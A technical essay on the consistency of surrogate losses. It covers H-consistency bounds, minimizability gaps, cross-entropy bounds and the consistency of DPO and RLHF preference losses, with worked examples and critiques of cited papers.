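On the Gaussian example, the embedding loss nearly reaches the optimum of 0.30. Threshold search's cost is above the 0.35 that the best threshold on x₁ would achieve, so part of the gap comes from imperfect training or searching, not only from the restriction to linear functions. On German Credit, both losses that include the costs do better than threshold search, and they differ from each other by well under the standard error. On Diabetes, the embedding loss has the highest cost of the four. With only 500 examples from each dataset, the differences on the two three-class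 problems are mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

If limited capacity causes the gap, a more flexible model should narrow it. Finocchiaro and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-layer network. On the Gaussian example, cross-entropy with threshold search improved from 0.391 to 0.331, while the embedding loss stayed at about 0.30. On German Credit, the two were almost equal, at 0.614 and 0.608. On Diabetes, however, the network trained with cross-entropy had a cost of 0.754, with or without threshold search, compared with 0.652 for the embedding loss. It also did worse than the linear model trained with cross-entropy, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the gap there.

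A model trained for one cost ratio may perform poorly for another. Finocchiaro and colleagues therefore still see a use for ordinary cross-entropy when the costs are unknown or differ between users, provided the model is flexible enough to estimate η(x) well.

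## What do H-consistency bounds add?

Bayes consistency concerns unrestricted functions, and realizable H-consistency concerns data that some function in the class H labels perfectly. In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong began a research programme on the cases that neither covers. They sought what they called H-consistency bounds, inequalities that hold on every distribution, compare a classifier with the best one in H, and apply even when training does not fully minimize the surrogate loss.

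The estimation error of a function f in H is its risk minus the lowest risk in H. Each loss has its own estimation error, and ideally a small one for the surrogate would force a small one for the target. The examples with linear functions show that this can fail, so the bounds include a correction on each side:

target estimation error + target gap ≤ Γ(surrogate estimation error + surrogate gap).

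Γ is a non-decreasing concave function, such as Γ(t) = t or Γ(t) = √(2t). It depends on the surrogate and on H but not on the distribution. The two corrections, called minimizability gaps, do depend on the distribution.

### The minimizability gap

The minimizability gap of a loss is the lowest risk that a single function in H can reach, minus the average conditional risk when the best function in H is chosen separately for each input. The gap is never negative, because a separate choice for each input does at least as well as one choice for all of them. It is large when a function that suits some inputs does badly on others.

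The gaps arise in the proof. Yutao Zhong's dissertation, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives it in a general form. Let the regret of f at an input be its conditional risk there minus the lowest conditional risk of any member of H there. Suppose the target regret at every input is at most Γ applied to the surrogate regret. Since Γ is concave, Jensen's inequality gives the same relation between the average regrets. The average regret of f is its risk minus the average of the lowest conditional risks, and this difference equals its estimation error plus the gap.

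If H contains all measurable functions, both gaps are zero for the losses considered here, because such a function can take the best value at every input. Estimation error is then the same as excess risk, and the inequality becomes

target excess ≤ Γ(surrogate excess).

With Γ = ψ⁻¹, this is Bartlett and colleagues' theorem for convex calibrated losses. A loss's gap is also zero for any smaller class whose lowest risk equals the lowest over all measurable functions.

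Mao and colleagues write in their paper on growth rates that the gaps vanish in realizable cases. This is true of the logistic loss if H is closed under scaling, because scaling up correct scores drives the loss to zero. It isn't true of every surrogate. In the earlier example where the squared loss misplaced a threshold, some linear function labelled all the data correctly, but the lowest squared loss that any function in the class achieved was 0.27. The squared loss could be zero at each input taken separately, so the surrogate gap is 0.27.

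### A bound for two classes

Zhong's dissertation works out Γ for linear functions w·x + b on inputs of length at most 1, where the length of w is at most W and b is between −B and B. For the hinge loss,

Γ(t) = t / min(B, 1).

The constant B appears because at x = 0 no score can exceed B in absolute value. Suppose B ≤ 1 and |2η − 1| = θ at this input, where η is the probability of the label +1. The best available score has conditional hinge risk 1 − θB, while a score with the wrong sign has at least 1. A wrong label therefore adds θ to the target regret but may add only θB to the surrogate regret, so a given surrogate regret guarantees less about the target regret when B is smaller.

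The proof assumes that H can give either label to every input. The lowest conditional error at an input is then min(η, 1 − η), as it is for unrestricted functions, so the target gap is the best error rate in H minus the Bayes risk.

### The bound for cross-entropy

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves a bound for softmax cross-entropy with any number of classes. It assumes that H is symmetric, meaning that the score of each class comes from the same family of functions and we can choose the scores independently. It also assumes that H is complete, meaning that each score can take any real value at any input. Linear functions with an unbounded constant term satisfy both assumptions. Under these assumptions, Γ is the inverse of the ψ-transform of the two-label logistic loss, so Γ(t) is at most √(2t) regardless of the number of classes.

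To see why, suppose the classifier predicts class i at some input, although class k is more probable by β. The softmax probability of i is then at least as high as that of k. Completeness guarantees that some member of H keeps the sum of these two softmax probabilities fixed at that input but splits it in proportion to the true probabilities of i and k. The resulting reduction in expected surrogate loss is smallest when the classifier had i and k almost tied, and it is then P·ψ(β/P), where P is the combined true probability of the two classes. This quantity falls as P grows, so the worst case is P = 1, where i and k are the only possible labels.

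If the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, predicting class 2 instead of class 1 raises the error rate by 0.1. Here P = 0.7, and the cross-entropy is at least 0.0072 above its minimum, whereas the general bound guarantees a gap of only 0.0050.

Some losses have no useful bound. Zhong's dissertation shows this for the Weston–Watkins hinge loss with three or more classes and a symmetric, complete H. Any function that bounds the target estimation error by the surrogate's must be at least 1/6 everywhere, even when the surrogate's error is zero. This agrees with the inconsistency described earlier. If the class probabilities are just under 1/2, just over 1/3 and about 1/6, minimizing the surrogate gives the first two classes the same score, and choosing the less likely one raises the target error by almost 1/6.

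### The bound on a class where training fails

The class f(x) = wx is a good test, since minimizing a convex calibrated loss there chose the wrong sign. In that example, 80% of the data is at x = 1 and 20% at x = −10, all with label +1; the best error rate in the class is 0.2, and the hinge minimizer w = −0.1 has a hinge risk of 0.88 and an error rate of 0.8. (A score of zero counts as an error, as before.)

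For each input alone, some w gives the right label and a hinge loss of zero. Both averages of the lowest conditional risks are therefore zero. The target gap is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and the hinge gap is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88. Since w can be any number, the class is complete on these inputs and Γ(t) = t. At the hinge minimizer, the surrogate estimation error is zero and the target estimation error is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the inequality reads

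0.6 + 0.2 ≤ 0 + 0.88, or 0.8 ≤ 0.88.

The bound holds, although the minimizer's error rate is 0.6 above the best in the class. Other losses do no better:

| Loss | Surrogate gap | Γ(surrogate gap) | Target estimation error allowed at the minimum | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Logistic | 0.656 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| Exponential | 0.956 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

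None of these bounds rules out the wrong sign.

A surrogate loss can satisfy an H-consistency bound without being H-consistent. H-consistency requires the target estimation error to vanish with the surrogate's, but the bound allows a remainder of Γ(surrogate gap) minus the target gap. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that driving the surrogate estimation error to zero cannot in general guarantee the same for the error rate, and they cite the known results on linear models.

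Zhong's dissertation makes the distinction easy to miss. It first defines an H-consistency bound without gaps and notes that such a bound implies H-consistency if its function is continuous and zero at zero, but its general theorems include the gaps. In the class wx, a hinge loss bound without gaps would need a function that is at least 0.6 at zero, so the bound could not imply H-consistency.

The same inequality is much more informative when the gap is small. Suppose only 1% of the data is at x = −10 and 99% is at x = 1. The hinge minimizer is then w = 1, with a hinge risk of 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. The hinge gap is 0.11 and the target gap is 0.01, so the minimizer's error rate can be at most 0.10 above the best in the class. Any negative w has an error rate 0.98 above the best, so the bound proves that the minimizer has the right sign. The same is true of every w whose hinge risk is less than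 0.88 above the minimum. The loss and the class alone don't imply this, because both are the same as in the failed example.

### When the class changes the inequality

The numbers 0.8 and 0.88 also appeared when we applied the ordinary ψ inequality to this example. They match because, in a complete class, some member of H takes the best possible score at any given input, so the average of the lowest conditional risks equals the lowest risk over all measurable functions. Estimation error plus gap therefore equals excess risk, for both the target and the surrogate. For complete classes, an H-consistency bound with Γ = ψ⁻¹ is the ordinary excess-risk bound in different terms, and the cross-entropy bound for symmetric, complete classes is also an excess-risk bound.

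Zhong's dissertation contains a similar criticism of a cross-entropy bound for linear functions that Zheng and colleagues proved in 2023. They assumed a condition that makes the gaps equal to the approximation errors (the lowest risk in H minus the lowest over all measurable functions). Zhong objects that their bound therefore reduces to an excess-risk bound that does not depend on H. Bounds for a complete H reduce in the same way.

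The bounds do add something when H limits the size of the scores. In the patient example, pattern A covers 60% of patients (η = 0.9) and pattern B covers 40% (η = 0.3). Suppose H contains every function of the symptoms with values between −½ and ½. The lowest hinge risk in H is then 0.68, compared with 0.36 for unrestricted scores. The whole difference counts as surrogate excess in the ψ inequality, which therefore allows a target excess of up to 0.32 at this minimum. But H contains a function that gives the best available score at every input, so both gaps are zero, and the H-consistency bound, with Γ(t) = 2t, proves that the minimizer reaches the Bayes risk. If training stops with a hinge risk of 0.73, the H-consistency bound limits the target excess to 0.10, while the ψ inequality allows 0.37.

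*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. A surrogate's minimizability gap is never larger than its approximation error and can be strictly smaller, even when the labels contain no noise. For cross-entropy, the size of this difference follows from a formula in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. If there are n classes and every score must lie between −Λ and Λ, the lowest cross-entropy at an input whose label is certain is

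ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−2Λ)).

With ten classes and Λ = 2, this is 0.15, which the approximation error includes but the gap does not. With Λ = 5, it is only 0.0004, so the advantage over an ordinary excess-risk bound becomes negligible when large scores are allowed.

### Choosing between losses

Proponents of H-consistency bounds argue that they are more useful than Bayes consistency because they apply at a finite surrogate error, take the hypothesis class into account, and help people choose a loss. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* tests the last claim on a family of losses with a parameter τ. Each loss depends only on p, the softmax probability of the true class. Setting τ = 1 gives cross-entropy. Setting τ = 2 gives 1 − p, so minimizing that loss is the same as maximizing the expected accuracy that Osband used.

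The experiment trained ResNet-34, an image network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). For each loss, it used the best of three initial learning rates. Accuracies are averaged over three runs, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The third column gives the paper's upper bound on Γ for n classes.

| τ | Loss | Γ(t) at most | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
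|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/p − 1 | √(2t) | 87.4 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 | 2(1/√p − 1) | √(2.12t) | 90.3 | 65.5 |
| 1 | −ln p | √(2t) | 92.6 | 70.9 |
| 1.5 | 2(1 − √p) | √(2√n·t) | 92.0 | 69.9 |
| 2 | 1 − p | n·t | 90.4 | 9.0 |

The paper attributes the ranking to how Γ and an upper bound on the minimizability gap change with τ. From τ = 0 to τ = 1, Γ hardly changes, but the gap's upper bound falls. Above τ = 1, the gap's upper bound keeps falling, but Γ grows with the number of classes. Cross-entropy (τ = 1) has the largest τ for which Γ doesn't grow this way, and it has the highest accuracy on both datasets. The paper also mentions that the loss with τ = 2 is hard to optimize. Zhong's dissertation repeats the comparison and the explanation.

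The ranking fits the theory, but the experiment does not show that the theory explains it. The paper compares upper bounds on the gaps without measuring the gaps themselves, and one loss can have a lower upper bound than another without having a smaller gap. Mao and colleagues also describe realizable problems, where the gaps are zero, as particularly relevant to complex neural networks. If the gaps are close to zero for ResNet-34, they cannot explain why τ = 0 does 13 points worse than τ = 1 on CIFAR-100, and neither can the √(2t), which is the same for both losses.

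The number of classes does not convincingly explain the collapse at τ = 2 either. If a network predicts the wrong class, it gives the true class a probability p of at most one half, so the loss 1 − p is at least one half. The error rate is therefore at most twice the average loss, however many classes there are. When labels are nearly certain and the hypothesis class can fit them, this bound replaces the factor of 100 with a factor of 2.

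The same argument shows that the network trained with τ = 2 did not get close to the minimum of its own loss. It is wrong on 91% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so its average loss on them is at least 0.455. The network trained with cross-entropy is wrong on 29%. Multiplying all of that network's scores by a large constant pushes p toward 1 on the images it gets right and toward 0 on the others. This brings the average of 1 − p close to 0.29, so a network of the same architecture could have had a much lower loss. The surrogate estimation error was therefore large, and that error is an input to an H-consistency bound, not something the bound limits.

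A possible reason is how the gradients weight different examples. For a loss in this family, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has size p^(τ − 1)·(1 − p), so examples with a low p get relatively less weight as τ rises. At τ = 2 the weight is p(1 − p), as in Osband's ImageNet experiment. Changing the learning rate can offset a difference in overall scale, but not a difference in the examples' relative weights.

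### Can we know the gap?

Zhong's dissertation describes the minimizability gap as a property of the class and the distribution that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Computing it requires the lowest risk in H and the lowest conditional risk at every input, which depends on the unknown label probabilities. A trained model's loss on new data gives an upper limit for the first. For a nonnegative loss, the second is at least zero, so the surrogate estimation error plus the gap is at most the model's own surrogate risk. This gives a measurable limit on the right-hand side of the inequality, but the resulting guarantee is often loose. As with the ψ-transform, a very low cross-entropy by itself limits the error rate more tightly.

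More data does not remove the gap. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* derives a guarantee for the function in H that minimizes the average loss on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target estimation error ≤ Γ(surrogate gap + 4R + 2L·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))) − target gap.

R measures how well the losses of functions in H can fit random noise on m examples, and L is an upper limit on the loss. For many classes, R and the last term inside Γ both shrink to zero as m grows, but the gaps stay the same. In the example where wx with the hinge loss fails, the guarantee is still 0.88 − 0.2 = 0.68 with unlimited data. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* also includes the gaps in its bounds for finite samples.

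One response is to refine Γ. In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao and colleagues let the relation between the two regrets vary with the classifier and the input. The bound then multiplies both the surrogate estimation error and the surrogate gap by a factor γ(f) that depends on the classifier f. For a suitable f, this can give a tighter bound than a single worst-case constant. But when the surrogate estimation error is zero, the bound still equals Γ(γ(f) × surrogate gap) minus the target gap, and training longer cannot reduce it.

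A better rate doesn't remove the gaps either. The smooth linear-core losses that Mohri and Zhong introduced in 2026 have Γ(t) = t for complete classes, but the inequality still includes the gaps. For the linear-core loss described earlier, the minimum in the failed wx example is at w ≈ −0.19, where the surrogate risk and the gap are both 1.83. The linear bound therefore allows a target error of up to 1.83, which is no restriction because an error rate can't exceed 1. The exact ψ-transform of the loss lowers this bound to 0.99, which still permits the minimizer's error rate of 0.8, although the best in the class is 0.2. The linear rate helps once the sum of estimation error and gap is small, and here the gap alone is too large.

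Zhong's dissertation and Mao and colleagues analyse the conditions under which surrogate gaps are zero or small, taking into account both the distribution and the complexity of H. They recommend cross-entropy in those cases, because its Γ does not grow with the number of classes. To use such a result, we have to assume that the data meet the conditions.

Changing the scoring functions can also bring the gap to zero. The S-shaped scoring functions of Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, described in the previous section, do this for the weighted hinge loss if the class contains the optimal boundary, although they do not put it in these terms. A small surrogate estimation error then guarantees a nearly optimal decision rule, but that error is harder to reduce because the optimization problem is no longer convex.

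## Are the losses used to train language models on preferences consistent?

Training a language model on preferences also uses a surrogate loss. Someone sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the choices directly.

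Both methods use the logistic loss on differences between scores. Let s(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let w be +1 if the person prefers y to y′ and −1 otherwise. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−w(s(x, y) − s(x, y′)))).

In RLHF, s is the reward model's output. In DPO, it is β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the model being trained and the reference model it started from, and β is a positive constant.

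Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, take as the target the share of pairs that the scores put in the wrong order, which is the zero-one loss applied to pairs. Whether the earlier theory carries over depends on how people choose between responses. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), and that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)))). The log-odds of each choice then equal the difference in rewards, so the scoring function s = r* minimizes the expected logistic loss on every pair at once. The logistic loss is therefore consistent for ranking if training can reach any scoring function.

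Without Bradley–Terry, it can fail even then. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. The order A, B, C is wrong on 30% of choices, which is the lowest possible rate. But the logistic loss is lowest when B scores about 1.17, A 1.03 and C 0, and the order B, A, C is wrong on 37%. At the minimum, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins, and B wins more often in total than A. Gölz and colleagues, whom Mohri and Zhong cite, found that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up such wins. (Mohri and Zhong write that minimizability gaps vanish when H contains all measurable functions. Here the surrogate gap is positive, because no single set of scores matches all three log-odds.)

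### A pair that no model can separate

Mohri and Zhong's main negative result concerns restricted classes. They make three assumptions about H:

- For any pair of responses, some function in H ranks the pair correctly, whichever response is the better one.
- H contains the function that scores everything zero.
- For every ε > 0, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H.

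They call the last property equicontinuity. For example, it holds if the score is a linear function of a response's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), the weight vector has length at most 10, and embeddings can be arbitrarily close. Two responses whose embeddings are 0.001 apart then have scores that differ by at most 0.01.

An H-consistency bound limits the sum of the target loss's estimation error and minimizability gap to at most a function Γ of the same sum for the surrogate loss. The theorem is that, under these assumptions, any non-decreasing Γ that is continuous at zero and gives a valid bound for all distributions must be at least 1 everywhere. Such a bound is useless because an error rate never exceeds 1. The proof uses a distribution with a single pair. Let φ be the surrogate loss as a function of the margin.

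1. Choose ε, then a pair whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. Suppose everyone prefers the second response.
2. Some function in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error is 0. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are zero.
3. The zero function gives a tie. By convention, a tie counts as choosing the first response, so the zero function's error is 1.
4. The surrogate risk of the zero function is φ(0), and no function in H has a risk below φ(ε). The zero function's surrogate estimation error is therefore at most φ(0) − φ(ε).
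5. So Γ(φ(0) − φ(ε)) must be at least 1 for every ε. As ε shrinks, φ(0) − φ(ε) tends to zero, and continuity gives Γ(0) ≥ 1.

For the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the zero function has a risk of 0.693 and no function in H gets below 0.688.

If a tie counts as half an error, this proof shows only that Γ ≥ 1/2. The theorem can be proved without the tie, though, because by the first assumption some function in H ranks the pair strictly the wrong way. Its surrogate risk is at most φ(−ε), which is also close to the minimum when ε is small, and its error is 1 however ties are counted.

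Mohri and Zhong adapt this argument from earlier work on ranking in general. In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved the same result for ranking pairs of inputs, with nearly the same proof, and showed that it covers linear functions and networks with one hidden layer when the weights are bounded. They also obtained Γ ≥ 1/2 for a second version, in which each input has its own label and a tie counts as half an error. Their remedy was to abstain, with a penalty, on pairs closer together than a threshold γ. For the hinge loss and linear functions with weight vectors of length at most W, this gives Γ(t) = t/min(Wγ, 1), so the problem comes only from close pairs.

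Pairs close enough for abstention may be rare. Mao and colleagues trained an image network to rank pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs by class number, and it misranked 8.33% of test pairs. At a threshold of 0.3, no test pair was close enough for abstention. At 0.7, with each abstention counted as a loss of 0.1, the average loss was 8.25%, which differs from 8.33% by less than the variation between runs.

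### How far the theorem reaches

Because the bad pair in the proof is chosen after ε, the proof rules out a single guarantee for all distributions but does not give a distribution on which minimizing the surrogate fails. If the pair is fixed first and the best function in H separates it by 0.01 in the right direction, a tie or a wrong ranking has an excess logistic loss of at least 0.005. Training that ends less than 0.005 above the minimum therefore ranks the pair correctly. This resembles the earlier example of infinitely many clinics, where the loss was calibrated but not uniformly. With many pairs, minimizing the loss can still fail if no single function in H suits them all, but this is the problem of restricted classes from the previous two sections and does not depend on close pairs.

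Mohri and Zhong write that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In their proof, the excess loss goes to zero while the loss itself stays near 0.69. If the logistic loss is near zero, the ranking error must be small, because the ranking error is at most the loss divided by ln 2.

The third assumption is also restrictive. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy it because they are continuous functions, but the assumption needs one limit on score differences that holds for every function in the class. Suppose H is closed under scaling. For any pair, some function in H scores the two responses differently, and multiplying that function by a constant can make the difference as large as we like. So no pair has scores within ε of each other under every function, and the theorem applies only to models with bounded scores. Elsewhere in the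 paper, they describe language models as having unbounded scores. They also prove that DPO's loss is consistent on a finite set of pairs if the labels are certain, some model ranks every pair correctly, and that model's scores can be scaled up.

Even with bounded scores, the theorem never strictly applies to a language model with a finite vocabulary and limited text length. Such a model has only finitely many possible prompts and responses. By the first assumption, each pair has a largest achievable score difference above zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the smallest of these differences is also above zero, and the third assumption fails for any ε below it. The theorem may still describe a practical difficulty, because this smallest difference could be tiny, and a guarantee that depends on it would be very weak.

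### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong's first remedy is to allow only scoring functions that separate every pair by at least γ. For the logistic loss, this gives Γ(t) = t/γ. But if a continuous function reverses the order of two responses as the prompt varies, it must give them equal scores at some point, so ordinary networks do not meet the requirement. Mohri and Zhong therefore change the loss, replacing φ(m) with φ(m − γ). A correctly ordered example then has a high loss until its margin is well above γ.

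The bound they prove for this loss contains an extra term, the margin approximation gap. When we write out all its terms, most of them cancel and leave

ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / φ(−γ).

This is the textbook argument that a loss lying above the zero-one loss limits the error rate, and it also holds for the ordinary logistic loss, where γ = 0. It does not remove the problem in the theorem's example. With γ = 1 and scores that differ by at most 0.01, a tie has a shifted logistic loss of 1.313 and no function has a loss below 1.306, so a tie is still nearly optimal. Even at the minimum loss, the bound allows an error rate of 0.99. Mohri and Zhong note that shifting the exponential loss only multiplies it by a constant.

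The shifted logistic loss is still convex with a negative slope at zero, so it is calibrated on each pair. But under Bradley–Terry, its best score differences don't add up across responses, as they do for the ordinary logistic loss. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, so A beats C with log-odds of 2. With γ = 1, the best differences are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. No three scores produce all of them, because the first two sum to 3.30. The shift therefore creates a minimizability gap even if H contains the true reward.

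A fixed margin also treats responses that mean nearly the same thing like any other pair. Mohri and Zhong's second proposal, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses, measured by comparing their embeddings. The margin is near zero for two paraphrases and large for a correct answer and an unrelated one. The theorem is an odd justification for this, because its bad pairs are responses that the model can hardly tell apart, and on those pairs SA-DPO is almost the same as DPO. A better justification is that confusing two paraphrases does little harm, but that changes the intended objective, because the share of misranked pairs counts every mistake equally.

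They also recommend losses that grow faster for negative margins, such as the cubic hinge loss max(0, 1 − m)³. Suppose a model can separate scores by at most 1 and γ = 3. If it separates every pair by 1 in the right order, the bound on its error is 0.42 for the cubic hinge loss and 0.70 for the logistic loss. But a pair separated by 1 in the wrong order contributes 1.95 to the cubic bound and 1.32 to the logistic one. So fast growth can be a disadvantage when labels are noisy, as it was for linear classifiers with a few distant points.

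### Experiments with margins

Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated feedback. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a smaller dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference model. They set SA-DPO's average margin to match SimPO's, about 0.7. The table gives the share of test pairs ordered correctly, averaged over five runs. Pairs whose difference in meaning is above the median are "distinct", and those below it are "ambiguous".

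| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO's gains over DPO are mostly two to two and a half points, but 11 points on the most ambiguous pairs. In a test of generated text, the PairRM model rated SA-DPO's response higher than DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so SA-DPO is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The ratings also came from a model rather than people.

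Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 synthetic pairs of near-identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO at 0.003. Mohri and Zhong say DPO stopped there because it enforces a margin on synonyms, but standard DPO has no margin. For the same scores, subtracting a margin can only raise the logistic loss, so relaxing the margin cannot explain SA-DPO's lower loss. SA-DPO also ended with the larger reported separation, 6.3 against 1.7. On Anthropic's human preference data, with γ = 1 and few trainable parameters, the final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. People often disagree about such comparisons, so 99.7% may reflect memorized labels.

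These experiments are evidence that margins can help in practice. They don't test the theorem, since label noise, limited data and limited capacity could all explain DPO's errors.

### Is ranking accuracy the right target?

People use a language model to generate responses, and the order of its scores on given pairs affects them only indirectly. In RLHF, the explicit objective of the second stage is

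average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved. The best model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β), so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best model gives the top response a probability of 67%. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same but the probability is 49%. A surrogate that is consistent only for ranking would not be enough here. Under Bradley–Terry, the logistic loss provides more, because its minimizer recovers the differences in reward.

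DPO comes from taking the formula for the best model, solving it for the reward r, and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This works if the language model can represent any distribution over responses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when it can't. They judge RLHF and DPO by the RLHF objective with the true reward, and assume Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimization.

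| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may do better |

A policy is a rule for choosing responses, here the language model's probabilities. In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the language model can through DPO's scores. Shi and colleagues tested a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and found the predicted pattern when they restricted GPT-2 Large models by freezing some of their layers. The methods can also perform differently when data is limited. In one constructed task, the reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons,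 a reward model that exploits this has an error of order k·ln(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes a model worse even with unlimited clean data. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The second response is the best, and raising its probability requires a negative θ.

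Now suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO's score difference for this pair is βθ and the true reward difference is 1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 1/β. With β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. RLHF with the true reward gives θ ≈ −0.05 and an average reward of 2.02. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO also moves θ in the right direction, to about −0.04.

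Gopalan and colleagues explain this as a projection. DPO selects the reward closest to the true one from those the language model can represent, and the frequency of each comparison determines how closeness is measured. If the model can represent the true reward, the frequencies don't matter. The example also shows that the two targets differ. DPO puts the first and third responses in the right order, so its ranking error on the comparison data is almost as low as possible, but the model now generates the best response less often than before.

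### Does the reference model matter?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only under the further condition that the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other one. This condition can fail if the reference model strongly favors the worse response. Suppose β = 0.1, the better response's reward is higher by 0.1, and the reference model makes the worse response ten times as likely. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7, which still leaves the worse one about 3.7 times as likely.

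Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their preference data violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. They conclude that on such pairs DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred response, while the best RLHF policy favors the other response.

That conclusion depends on treating each label as fixed. If the preferred response always wins, the logistic loss keeps falling as its score rises and never reaches a minimum. But under the Bradley–Terry model, people in this example would choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. DPO's expected loss is then lowest at a score difference of 0.1. This gives exactly the RLHF policy, in which the worse response is 3.7 times as likely as the better one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the best policy favors. Their condition is therefore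 unnecessary when the model can represent the best policy and the data reflect the true probabilities. This agrees with the result of Shi and colleagues.

In practice, a dataset may contain only one choice per pair, and a flexible model can then raise its score differences without limit. A reward model fitted to the same choices has the same problem, so this alone does not distinguish DPO from RLHF. The two differ when DPO is trained on fixed labels and RLHF on the true reward.

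The quality of the reference model still matters. Yang and colleagues trained reference models on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then applied DPO and their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), to the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 17.2% with DPO and 27.6% with CPO. CPO adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards giving the preferred response a higher probability, which leads to a margin in the loss. The RLHF optimum retains much of a bad reference model's behavior when β is large compared with the differences in reward, so CPO's higher win rate is not evidence that DPO misses that optimum.

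## Does consistency justify calling the target the real objective?

Two works on learning a loss function from data seem to contradict each other about the goal of training, but they can both be right. *Learning Effective Loss Functions Efficiently* (2019) is describing what people want from a model when it says that lowering the training loss is "rarely (if ever) the ultimate goal", because people judge a model on new data and often by a different metric. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, is describing what an algorithm computes when it says that the ultimate goal of a learning algorithm is to find a model that minimizes the loss.

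The word "objective" has at least four senses here:

- The computed objective is the function whose gradient changes the parameters.
- The intended objective is what the designers want.
- The standard of judgement is the measure by which people evaluate the result.
- The explanatory objective is the goal that best explains how the training process behaves.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter with the logistic loss. The computed objective is the average logistic loss on a sample of old mail. The intended objective is satisfied customers, and the standard of judgement is the filter's error rate on recent mail. Which of these three best explains the training process is a separate question.

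The computed objective is by definition the surrogate, whether or not the surrogate is consistent. So Bayes consistency could make the target "the real objective" only in one of the other three senses.

### From consistency to purpose

The argument would go like this:

1. Minimizing the surrogate minimizes the target.
2. What a procedure reliably brings about is what it is for.
3. So the target is the procedure's objective.

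"What it is for" could mean the intended or the explanatory objective, and the argument has the same problems either way. Step 1 holds only under the conditions given in the earlier sections. Even if we grant it, the argument's weak point is step 2, the reliability premise.

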